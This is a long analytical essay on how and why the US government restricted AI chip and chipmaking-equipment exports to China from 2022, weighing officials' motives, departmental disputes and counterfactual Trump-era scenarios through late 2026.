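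None of the accounts gives an exact date for the addition of AI chips to the plan. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the directorate was pushing for limits on both chips and equipment before the strategy paper of summer 2021, so chips were probably in the plan by then. An anecdote about Russia suggests that they were at least added before the end of that year.

### The China plan is used on Russia

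In December 2021, as Russia massed troops on Ukraine's border, Sullivan asked at a Christmas party why the United States wouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China, two people familiar with the matter told The Wire China. He meant using the foreign direct product rule. The United States applied the rule to all of Russia immediately after the invasion in February 2022, whereas the earlier Huawei version had covered only that company and its affiliates.

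The remark is secondhand, but it suggests that AI chips were already part of the China plan. In October 2022 BIS used the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, supercomputers and the 28 named organizations, but not to ban foreign chipmaking equipment, which Buchanan told ChinaTalk would have been a more aggressive option. Sullivan was therefore probably thinking of chips, unless the plan changed a great deal in the next ten months.

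If the anecdote is right, officials planned the China rule before the Russia controls, so those controls did not inspire it, and it would probably have existed without the war. The Russia controls did give BIS practice with a country-wide rule. They also gave Sullivan a recent success, which he cited in September 2022 as proof that such measures could work. But the war took up much of the same officials' time and may have delayed the China rule.

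### What were they afraid of?

Former officials gave WIRED several reasons for denying China the chips. Some explicitly had artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, meaning AI that outperforms people in every intellectual field. Others worried about particular uses, such as propaganda, automated hacking and the design of biological weapons. Some were concerned mainly about the report on Phytium's chips and hypersonic missiles, rather than about AI.

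Some officials also feared that AI would speed up AI research. A country whose best system can do part of that research would build its next system faster, and the one after that faster still. A rival that started slightly behind could then fall further behind each year, even if it worked just as hard. In most technologies a lead tends to shrink as others copy it, so the fear that a lead in AI would grow gave these officials a special reason to act early and accept serious drawbacks.

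The Carnegie Endowment describes a related belief among the staff, that AI abilities would grow exponentially with computing power, so small measures early on would have large effects later. Scaling laws predict that a developer with less computing power will have a worse model, but not that the gap will keep widening. An early lead would grow only with some further effect, such as better AI speeding up research or earning the money for more chips. In 2021 the belief was a reasonable guess that nobody could prove, and Buchanan admits the same about his group's views in general.

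It is hard to tell how much AGI mattered. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Biden officials considered restrictions essential to winning a race to AGI, but the source it cites is a consulting firm's explanation of the term, so WIRED's interviews are better evidence. According to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, Sullivan organized a simulation of a US–China AI race in the White House Situation Room in 2022, with AGI as one possible outcome. The simulation shows that senior officials were considering AGI that year, though perhaps only after the October rule.

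Buchanan now plays down AGI. He told ChinaTalk that the chip controls made sense without it, because the same chips could help with nuclear weapons and codebreaking. A ban based on technology that doesn't exist yet is easier to attack, so he has a reason to prefer this argument. The argument also fits the supercomputer controls better than it fits the AI chip limit, which the A100 exceeds only because of its speed at AI arithmetic. Still, an official could want that limit because of ordinary military AI, as Estevez did. WIRED reports that he wanted China's military to lag behind whether or not a sudden leap in AI was coming.

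The policy was stronger because its supporters had different motives. An official who thought AGI was fantasy could still support it because of drones or hacking. But the people who expected AI to have the most far-reaching effects had the most reason to insist on quickly denying the chips to all of China.

### Treasury, Commerce and the chip companies

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Pentagon and the Departments of State and Energy sided with the National Security Council, while the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US trade representative wanted to do less. All of them accepted that some controls were necessary.

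The Treasury objected most. Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, supported keeping China dependent on American technology for longer. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever Washington did, and thought the United States would have more influence in future talks about AI if Chinese systems ran on American hardware. In their view, a ban would push Beijing to build its own chip industry, and China might end up nearly as capable and no longer dependent on the United States.

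The Treasury's position on chips was close to what Khan and Flynn had recommended in 2020. They too had wanted to keep selling chips to China, to preserve its dependence and discourage Chinese substitutes. But Khan and Flynn trusted equipment controls to keep China behind, while the Treasury doubted that the United States could slow China down much. By 2022 Khan was working alongside the officials who argued for denying China the chips.

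Supporters of the ban replied that Xi Jinping was trying to replace American technology anyway, so continued sales would not keep China dependent on it for long. They added that the chips would meanwhile help China's military and hackers develop AI. Self-sufficiency had been official Chinese policy since 2014, so their reply works well against the claim that a ban would cause China to seek it, but less well against the claim that a ban would speed it up. Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips while they could get Nvidia's.

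Biden sided with the supporters of strict controls. Former officials told the Carnegie Endowment that he thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. But he wanted the controls to be narrow. The Wire China reports that he told his staff to "use a scalpel" on them, but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China in general. Officials could find support in those instructions for either a modest or a sweeping rule.

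The Commerce Department might have been the most serious obstacle, since BIS had to write and enforce the rule. Secretary Gina Raimondo shared some of the Treasury's doubts, but she had recruited Estevez, who had spent more than three decades at the Pentagon. Estevez told WIRED that he and Chhabra argued all the time but agreed on the direction. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra's group used existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

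It is less clear how much the chip companies delayed the rule. One former official told the Carnegie Endowment that Nvidia's lobbying was a "scorched-earth campaign", and Carnegie counts industry lobbying among the causes of the delay. But officials developed much of the policy in secret, and The Wire China reports that the 2022 controls surprised Nvidia, so much of its campaign probably came after August 2022, when it could affect later versions of the rule but not the original decision. The economic departments seem to have caused most of the delay before then.

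### Why August and October 2022?

If Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, the government could have issued them that spring. According to The Wire China, officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get Nvidia's H100, which the company was preparing to put into full production. The launch was effectively a deadline because BIS can stop future sales but cannot take back chips already delivered.

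The H100 explains only part of the AI chip limit. A threshold just above the A100 would have kept the H100 out of China while letting Nvidia continue its existing sales there. Officials needed the further argument about combining older chips to justify banning the A100 as well.

But talks with Japan and the Netherlands gave the administration a good reason to delay equipment restrictions until there was an agreement. Rasser and Wolf report that the White House had been discussing these restrictions with both governments since Biden's inauguration. If only the United States acted, its equipment makers would lose sales to Japanese and Dutch competitors. The administration went first anyway. Estevez called this a "down payment" to show the allies that Washington would accept losses of its own, and in January 2023 both governments agreed to follow. The administration had less reason to delay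 the AI chip limit, since it concerned only a few products, according to WIRED.

China's progress in manufacturing may have added to the urgency. In July 2022, analysts who had taken apart a Chinese cryptocurrency-mining chip reported that SMIC had made it with a 7 nm process, well beyond the 14 nm it was known to produce in volume. That was a reason to hurry with the equipment controls but a weak one for banning the A100, and a skeptic could have used it to argue that China would soon make its own substitutes. Former officials do not mention the chip when they explain the timing to WIRED or the Carnegie Endowment.

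Officials do mention Taiwan. After Pelosi's visit on August 2, China sent almost 200 aircraft into Taiwan's air defense zone within about a week, sailed more than a dozen warships around the strait and fired missiles into the surrounding waters. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". Another told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response, but that the exercises had made it clearer that the US needed to act quickly.

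The dates support the second official's account. The government wrote to Nvidia only 24 days after the visit, too soon for it to have designed the policy in response. More likely, the crisis made it easier to go ahead, because officials had worried about damaging relations with Beijing and those relations were now already bad. Without the visit, the controls might have come some weeks or months later, but a much longer delay seems unlikely because the H100 was about to go on sale.

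### What former officials gain from calling it old or new

Sullivan has described the policy as both a break and a continuation. In his September 2022 speech, he dropped the aim of staying a couple of generations ahead, and Kevin Wolf called the speech "transformational" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. But in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, Sullivan said the Trump administration had "pioneered" this kind of restriction by keeping EUV machines out of China, and that Biden's team built on it.

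He gave that interview after Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the A100. If the controls were Trump's idea, Trump looks inconsistent for loosening them, and Republicans in Congress can defend them without defending Biden. Estevez had the same incentive to stress continuity.

Other former officials have reasons to stress what was new. Buchanan told ChinaTalk he was proud that the group had acted before the rest of the world recognized the importance of AI, an account that credits its members with foresight. Chhabra, who told the Carnegie Endowment that the United States was pushing back "for the first time", now leads national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, so his professional reputation still depends partly on how people judge the controls.

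Observers with less at stake also see both continuity and change. Robert Shaw, an export control specialist at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, said in Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024) that policy toward China had followed "a similar vector" since Obama. He was talking about the export control system in general, and the article adds that Biden's semiconductor policies were new.

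Former officials point to EUV machines and Huawei as evidence that the controls continued earlier policy. They describe the focus on computing power and the aim of the largest possible lead as new. Even those who stress continuity do not name an earlier attempt to keep AI chips from all of China.

### Did effective altruists cause the rule?

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The socialist magazine Jacobin has published the claim that people tied to the movement caused the chip controls, and there is a real connection. WIRED reports that Open Philanthropy, a funder aligned with the movement, launched CSET with a $55 million grant, and four CSET researchers then worked on AI policy in the White House. The fear of self-improving AI had also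 been common among effective altruists for years.

But the papers that CSET produced with this money recommended selling AI chips to most Chinese customers, and Flynn warned that a broad ban would backfire. Neither position fits a simple story of donors buying a policy. Other researchers close to effective altruism were also skeptical of such controls. In August 2019, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe argued in War on the Rocks that a state-led technology strategy on the Cold War model was inadequate for AI. Two of the three worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a center of effective altruist thought.

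The officials also had other backgrounds. McGuire came to the NSCAI from the State Department. Speaking at the Brookings Institution a week before the rule came out, Chhabra said it was great to be back with colleagues there (Brookings 2022). None of the three main accounts calls any of the group an effective altruist. The policy also needed the support of Sullivan, Biden, the Pentagon and Estevez, and the accounts connect none of them to the movement.

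These replies are stronger evidence that effective altruism did not dictate the policy than that the grant made no difference. People can change their minds after they write a paper, and all three accounts put the former CSET researchers at the center of the decision. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the NSCAI were the two most influential institutions outside government on these questions. From 2019, Open Philanthropy's money gave people who cared about both AI and chips a place to work together when few others in Washington were studying the connection. That probably helped them arrive in the White House with a shared plan for equipment and a shared belief that computing power was important. The grant could have had this effect even if none of the four shared the movement's beliefs.

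## Would a second Trump term from 2021 have restricted AI chips?

If Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, his government would probably still have tightened the controls on Chinese supercomputing centers and chip factories, but it probably would not have stopped A100 sales to all of China in 2022. Much of the evidence comes from the term he actually began in January 2025, in which he has restricted one AI chip, allowed its sale in return for a share of the revenue, and then approved a better one.

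### What a Trump victory changes

Most of the tools BIS used in October 2022 were in place by the end of 2020. The agency had already used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, put SMIC on the Entity List and sent individual companies letters about licenses. China would presumably have acted much the same under either president. The *Washington Post* would still have reported on Phytium's chips and their link to hypersonic missiles in April 2021, and Nvidia would still have launched the H100 in 2022.

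Some of the officials would have stayed too. Matt Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser whom Estevez credits with the EUV campaign, might well have been one of them. He resigned after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and that attack would hardly have happened if Trump had won.

But Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan, Saif Khan and Jason Matheny would probably have stayed outside the White House. They could have kept publishing, but their published advice was mainly to restrict chipmaking equipment. Trump's staff would have had to come up with the idea of denying AI chips to every Chinese buyer independently of them.

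They would also have needed a president willing to keep such a ban. Trump had reversed the ZTE ban at Xi Jinping's request, and in February 2020 he complained about officials who wanted to restrict chipmakers.

### Why the controls might have come anyway

Trump's government became stricter toward Chinese chip companies almost every year from 2018 to 2020, and officials such as Pottinger had no obvious reason to stop there. Liza Tobin, who was China director on the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, told The Wire China in 2025 that selling AI chips to China would unlock "their biggest constraint in the AI race". If Tobin already thought so in 2021, Trump's staff had at least one potential supporter of a ban.

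Republicans in Congress would probably have welcomed restrictions on AI chips. According to The Wire China, they cheered the October 2022 rule and wanted more. But they were approving of a rule the Biden administration had already issued, which is weaker evidence than if they had proposed one themselves. Before 2022, Republicans such as Marco Rubio had mostly complained about Huawei, ZTE and SMIC.

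The first months of 2025 provide better evidence of what Trump's officials wanted before anyone overruled them. In February, Hawkins, Koc and Leonard (2025) reported in *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* that the new team was planning to go further than Biden. It wanted Japanese and Dutch engineers to stop servicing chipmaking machines in China. Some officials wanted tighter limits on SMIC, and Biden's staff had found the new team receptive to cutting off the memory maker ChangXin.

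Some also wanted to restrict the chips that Nvidia had designed for China. The main one was the H20, which Nvidia introduced in late 2023 to comply with Biden's limits. It is too slow to be very useful for training large models, but its fast memory makes it good at running finished ones. Members of Biden's National Security Council had wanted to ban such chips before leaving office, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo declined. On April 9, 2025, less than three months into his term, Trump's government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. For a few months, Trump's policy on AI chips was stricter than Biden's had been.

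### The H20 becomes part of a trade deal

The restriction did not last. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump on July 10, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licenses. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and of AMD's MI308 on condition that the US government received 15 percent of the proceeds.

The Congressional Research Service notes two possible legal obstacles to this arrangement. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging a fee for a license. By late August the government had not written the deal into any rule, and Nvidia's finance chief said that some of the licenses would let it ship without paying.

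Officials then disagreed about what the H20 ban had been for. *Back to the Future*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, points out that the letter to Nvidia went out on the day Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent. China had just restricted exports of seven rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. In July, Trump's officials said for the first time that they had always meant the ban as a bargaining chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that they had dropped the ban in exchange for rare earth magnets, although the Treasury secretary had told the Senate that there would be no such trade.

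The claim that the ban was always a bargaining chip is hard to reconcile with what Hawkins and colleagues had reported in February, before the tariff fight. More likely, some officials wanted the ban for security reasons and the president decided it was more useful for bargaining. If so, this repeats the pattern of the ZTE case. In a Trump term from 2021, the staff could plausibly have approved an AI chip limit, but it is much more doubtful that the limit would have survived the president's next negotiation with Xi.

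Rhodium Group separates "foundational" controls, meant to hold back China's technology, from "transactional" ones, meant for bargaining. It counts limits on chipmaking equipment as foundational and expected Trump to keep them. Its example of a transactional control is the license requirement for chip design software. The US government imposed it in May 2025 and lifted it in July, after China had agreed to resume some rare earth sales.

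| Date | Step | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | BIS adds 42 Chinese organizations to the Entity List | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The government requires licenses for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS requires licenses for chip design software | Tighter |
| July 2025 | BIS lifts the software requirement, and Nvidia gets its assurances on the H20 | Looser |
| August 2025 | BIS approves the H20 and MI308 for a 15 percent share | Looser |
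| September 2025 | BIS adds 23 more Chinese organizations to the Entity List | Tighter |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | BIS approves licenses for almost 880,000 AI chips | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts chips for overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

Trump's officials also argued for selling chips to China. Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", so that Huawei would not have the Chinese market to itself. Khan and Flynn had made a similar case in 2020, so in 2021 an official who wanted to keep selling A100s to China could have quoted CSET in support.

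This argument leads back to the old sliding scale, because if the United States sells China chips slightly better than Huawei's best, the permitted chip improves whenever Huawei's does. Rhodium Group describes the H20 decision as an attempt to return to the policy in place before October 2022. The decision is therefore fairly direct evidence of the policy Trump's second-term advisers would have preferred if the October rule had never existed.

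### The H200 goes further

Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, again for a share of the revenue. Nvidia had weakened the H20 for the Chinese market, but the H200 is a full-strength chip, only one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line and far above the limit that BIS set in 2022.

The licenses covered 879,868 AI chips, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which draws on records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million, so BIS approved about a quarter. Tencent and its subsidiaries could receive 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Almost 580,000 of the chips were Nvidia's, according to the *Washington Post*, as quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale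 of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026).

The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Far fewer chips reached China than BIS had approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Beijing was one obstacle, and the first H200s arrived only in August 2026, after it began issuing import licenses case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling the chips there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The approvals still matter more than the deliveries for judging what Trump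 would have allowed.

### The data center rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that can't buy AI chips can rent access to them abroad. Engineers in Beijing, for example, can train a model over the internet on thousands of Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. Biden's government issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its final week, partly to prevent this. Trump's government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and then left this gap in the controls open for a year and a half.

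The replacement took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains its main terms:

- Exporters need a license for advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
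- Computing power is significant above a score of 12 million, added up over all the chips involved.
- Data centers that already served such customers above that level have 90 days to get a license.
- Exporters also need a license to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American-headquartered companies.

The score uses essentially the same formula as the limit of 4,800 in the October 2022 rule. An A100 scores 4,992, so the threshold is equal to

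12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 2,400 A100s.

A small Chinese company can still rent chips freely, but one that wants to train a leading model would normally need more than that.

The rule shows that Trump's government can restrict AI computing for all Chinese companies, whether or not they have military ties. In that respect it resembles the AI chip limit more than anything from his first term. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The Treasury was the main opponent of strict controls in 2022, so departments' positions evidently depend a good deal on who runs them.

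But the government acted under unusual pressure. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule came days after Huang resigned over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that Nvidia supplies. Lawyers were already predicting close scrutiny from Congress. Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026) reports that Huang was soon back in his job after Trump vouched for him. A Trump government in 2022 would have had no comparable scandal pushing it to act.

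Morrison Foerster finds a clear long-term trend toward stricter controls since October 2022, despite the reversals. Even if both parties keep extending the policy, that trend doesn't show that Trump would have issued the October rule himself, because later rules can depend on the earlier ones. The data center rule, for example, closes a gap in controls that already existed. There would be no need to stop Chinese companies from renting chips if they were free to buy them.

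### Would Congress have forced him?

In 2018 Congress gave way when Trump wanted to save ZTE. Something similar happened in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to remove the Gain AI Act, a chip measure, from the annual defense bill.

Congress was resisting more firmly by 2026. In July, Republican Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). It was one of three chip export measures that lawmakers wanted in the bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026). In September, Senate Democrats pressed Trump on chip controls as he met Xi (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

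On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). The measures had needed only his approval to go into the final defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet voted on that bill.

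The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require tracking of advanced AI chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment, after giving those governments 150 days to align their own rules.

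These bills are good evidence that Congress has changed since 2018, but weaker evidence of what it would have done in 2021–24. Republicans went this far against a Republican president only after the approval of hundreds of thousands of chips, and then the uproar around Huang. In 2021 Congress would have been objecting to an ordinary trade that most members had never heard of. Even the 2026 bill is milder than the October 2022 rule in one respect, because it would ban only the Blackwell class outright and leave the H200 to licensing. In 2022 BIS set its limit low enough to catch a chip that was already two years old.

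### How well do 2025 and 2026 stand in for 2021–24?

They are an imperfect substitute, and some of the differences make Trump look softer on China than he might have been earlier. In April 2025 he fired David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and his government later closed Feith's directorate. BIS lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export control policy and licenses. Some officials told The Wire China that the Nvidia and AMD deals came from these staff losses rather than a considered change of strategy. With Pottinger's team in place in 2021, Trump would have heard more objections. But he had a fully staffed council in 2018 and still rescued ZTE.

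China's rare earth controls also put Trump under pressure that he would not have faced in 2021. American carmakers and weapons makers need rare earth magnets, and Beijing showed in 2025 that it could withhold them. Without that threat, Trump would have had less reason to give up a chip control, although he had already given up the ZTE ban under much less pressure.

Nvidia mattered less in 2021 too. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent, so its total revenue must have grown more than fourfold. By 2025 the company was worth $4 trillion, and Huang could appeal directly to the president. A ban in 2021 would have cost less money and upset a less powerful company. A share of Nvidia's Chinese sales would also have been worth less.

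The last difference, however, would have made restrictions less likely in a term that began in 2021. In 2025 Trump inherited a limit on AI chips, which his officials could tighten with a letter. In 2021 his officials would have had to think of a limit, design the threshold and persuade several departments, which took Biden's staff more than a year of determined work. AI also got much less attention in 2021 than after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the president would have had less reason to listen to them.

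The events of 2025–26 are therefore fairly good evidence of how Trump treats an AI chip control when China has something to offer in exchange for relaxing it, but much weaker evidence of whether his staff would have proposed one.

### What would have happened to each part of the rule?

The controls on supercomputers and the 28 organizations would very likely have come anyway, perhaps within a year of the actual date. Trump's government had listed Sugon and its partners in 2019 and had created the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule, so it would only have had to combine the two. In 2025, it also kept adding Chinese names to the Entity List while it was making deals on chips. The main doubt is whether trade talks would have delayed the controls, since BIS reportedly held back new measures against China during the 2025 tariff talks.

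Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment were also likely, because Trump's officials pursued them in both terms and did not give them up in negotiations in 2025, as they did the restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip. The controls might have differed from the October 2022 rules, however. Judging by its record in 2018–20, BIS would have tightened the terms for SMIC, added other chipmakers to the Entity List and pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments about particular machines. It could instead have set a threshold covering every advanced chip factory in China, which would have left fewer gaps than restricting companies one by one.

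**Help from US persons.** Whether Trump would have restricted this help is harder to judge, and the chance was perhaps about even. BIS had the legal power, but nothing in the SMIC listing suggests that his officials had thought of using it on engineers who service machines. They plainly liked the idea once it existed, since in 2025 they asked Japan and the Netherlands to copy it. The restriction would probably have come only after stricter equipment controls had turned out to have gaps.

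A second Trump administration would probably not have imposed a limit on AI chips like the actual one by October 2022. The chance was perhaps one in five, because Trump's staff had no plan for it and he disliked measures of this kind. By January 2025, some restriction on AI chips for all of China was about as likely as not, because ChatGPT would have made AI a political subject halfway through the term. The restriction would probably have been weaker than Biden's. A government that thought in terms of a sliding scale could have banned the H100 and left the A100 on sale, and Trump could then have offered Beijing licenses for the H100 in the next round of trade talks.

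## Without the officials who pressed for it, how much later might the ban have come?

If Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan, Saif Khan, Jason Matheny and Chris McGuire had never joined the Biden administration, most of the October 2022 rule would probably still have come within a year or two, because other officials wanted it for other reasons. The limit on AI chips depended much more on these five officials. Without them, it would probably have come about two years late, and it might not have come at all.

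### Who would have taken their place

The simplest assumption is that the five officials' jobs would have gone to ordinary China specialists who worried about Chinese chipmaking and the Chinese military but had no strong view about computing power. But a replacement who had read the same research on scaling laws might have reached the same conclusions, and then the ban might have come when it did.

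Some critics of the controls also think this view of computing power mattered. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the 2022 measures to supporters of a "compute governance model", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling the chips it runs on.

The group had practical advantages too. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the White House technology staff used informal contacts with leading AI companies to assess the risks, and McGuire and Chhabra led the search for weak points in the chip supply chain and for legal powers to exploit them. Their replacements could have done the same work, but only once they saw a reason to.

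The five would still have argued for controls from outside the government. They could have published and testified, as McGuire did before a House subcommittee in November 2025, and Congress would have been much more interested in hearing from them once AI was in the news. This limits how long their absence from the White House could have delayed a ban.

### The parts that had other supporters

The controls on supercomputers and 28 named organizations depended least on the officials who pressed for the ban, and without them would probably have come within a few months of October 2022. The Pentagon was worried that the Chinese military was catching up, and the *Washington Post* had already embarrassed BIS with its report on Phytium. The House Foreign Affairs Committee mentions another failure that would have added to the pressure, in which a Chinese state-owned institute imported Intel and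 Nvidia chips for the country's top nuclear weapons laboratory. Alan Estevez, the Pentagon veteran who ran BIS from the spring of 2022, could have pushed these controls through with help from the Defense and Energy Departments, using the Huawei rule as a model.

The Wire China reports that the incoming officials were told during the transition to start work on controls on chipmaking equipment, so someone above them already wanted these controls. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told Congress that the Biden administration decided to expand Trump's actions against Jinhua, SMIC and EUV sales after seeing how much they had achieved. McGuire had a reason to give Trump credit, because he was asking a Republican-led subcommittee for stricter controls, but the record before 2021 supports him.

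Jake Sullivan would have been the natural sponsor of the equipment controls. He would also have had an urgent reason unrelated to AI. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022 and possibly a year earlier. A more cautious staff might have waited for an agreement with Japan and the Netherlands. Rasser and Wolf report that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo expected one to take up to nine months from the fall of 2022, so waiting could have delayed the equipment controls until mid-2023.

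**Help from US persons.** It is harder to find another sponsor for this restriction. BIS took a power designed for weapons programs and applied it to engineers who service chipmaking machines, a use that Rasser and Wolf call novel. Japan and the Netherlands placed few limits on servicing even after the US did. As of November 2025, according to McGuire, Dutch and Japanese companies kept staff at advanced SMIC and Huawei plants, and China probably could not have kept its ASML machines running without ASML's help. The two governments partly lacked the legal powers to restrict servicing, so their inaction does not prove that the idea was hard to think of. But controls on machines evidently don't lead automatically to this restriction. Estevez's staff might have added it in 2023 or 2024, after seeing Chinese plants make advanced chips on equipment they already owned.

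### Why a limit on AI chips had no obvious sponsor

Without these officials, the Pentagon would have been the most likely agency to push for the AI chip limit. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Pentagon's worries about the Chinese military made it more urgent to deny China the most advanced processors. But controls on supercomputers and military buyers might have satisfied the Pentagon. If it had wanted more, it would have had to overcome the Treasury and the Commerce Department without determined White House staff on its side.

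The United States also had no foreign example to follow. Rasser and Wolf point out that no other country restricted these chips, because they had so many commercial uses. Doug O'Laughlin of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises of October 2022 was that the United States would not sell AI chips to China at all.

Officials who wanted to wait would have had a respectable argument. Rasser and Wolf describe it, though they reject it: the computing power that developers use for the final training run of a large model was doubling about every ten months. Over two years that is an increase of

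2^(24/10) ≈ 5.3 times.

If the trend held, Chinese developers would need far more chips in 2024 than in 2022, so the United States could do more damage by cutting them off later. Rasser and Wolf reply that nobody can forecast technology well enough to pick the best moment, and that researchers were already looking for methods that need less computing power. Both replies are sound, but an official with no strong view about AI could easily have preferred to wait and keep the ban as a threat.

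The ban would therefore probably have needed a crisis to prompt it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee complains that BIS generally acts only after one, so the next question is which events might have qualified.

### ChatGPT and the October 2023 update

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than eight weeks after the October rule, so the US government never had to decide whether to ban AI chips in response to it. The government next took a major step on October 17, 2023, when it updated the rule ten and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

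The update closed the gap that Nvidia had used to sell the A800 and H800. BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so slowing a chip's connections no longer made it legal to sell. It also added a test of performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area. This test could cover data center chips that scored as low as 1,600, in case Chinese companies tried to make up for weaker chips by buying more of them.

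CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that BIS extended the restrictions to 43 more countries to stop Chinese companies from buying through third parties. The update also covered foreign facilities of companies headquartered in China. Rhodium Group's *All In* judged that the update kept to the spirit of the 2022 controls while asserting American authority abroad in new ways.

These accounts attribute the update to gaps in the first rule, not to ChatGPT. But AI had become a much bigger political subject in the meantime. By late October 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had held two of nine planned forums to prepare a broad AI law, according to CSET (2023). In August Biden had ordered the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. So even the Treasury, the main opponent of strict chip controls, could end up administering a restriction on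 Chinese AI. But Chhabra's staff was still in the White House, so we can't infer from the order what a different staff would have done.

The internal argument over the 2023 update is better evidence. For months, officials debated how powerful a chip Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. According to The Wire China, the Commerce Department proposed to permit one "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the three other departments involved and the White House rejected the idea. Raimondo and Estevez would still have run the Commerce Department in the alternative history, so a first limit on AI chips in late 2023 or 2024 might have followed their proposal. Such a limit would have stopped the H100 but left China a chip that calculated as fast as the A100.

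The three other departments might still have insisted on a stricter limit, but they were defending an existing policy, which takes less effort than proposing a new one. Raimondo's own view is unclear. After the update she warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to get around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." A year later, in December 2024, she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

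ChatGPT still looks like the most likely trigger for a later ban. Almost any official could see that it mattered without knowing about scaling laws. It would also have led Chinese companies to order Nvidia's best chips in large numbers, which would have alarmed people who had paid no attention to the trade before. Even so, the government would have needed time to respond. CSIS notes that Washington and its allies have shown they can update their chip controls about once a year, and a first limit would have been harder to write than an update.

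### Huawei's phone and the December 2024 update

At the end of August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. The October 2022 rule was supposed to stop Chinese factories at a much older node. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it used multipatterning, which prints a complicated pattern in several simpler steps on older equipment.

The October 2023 update came only seven weeks after the phone, too soon for the phone to have been its origin, since departments had already been debating the thresholds for months. A clearer response came on December 2, 2024, when BIS issued a package of controls and said that many of the new limits on equipment were meant to make multipatterning harder. CSIS lists eight main changes, including these:

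- the first China-wide limit on advanced high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI chips, which makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip;
- controls on more chipmaking machines, including some for producing that memory;
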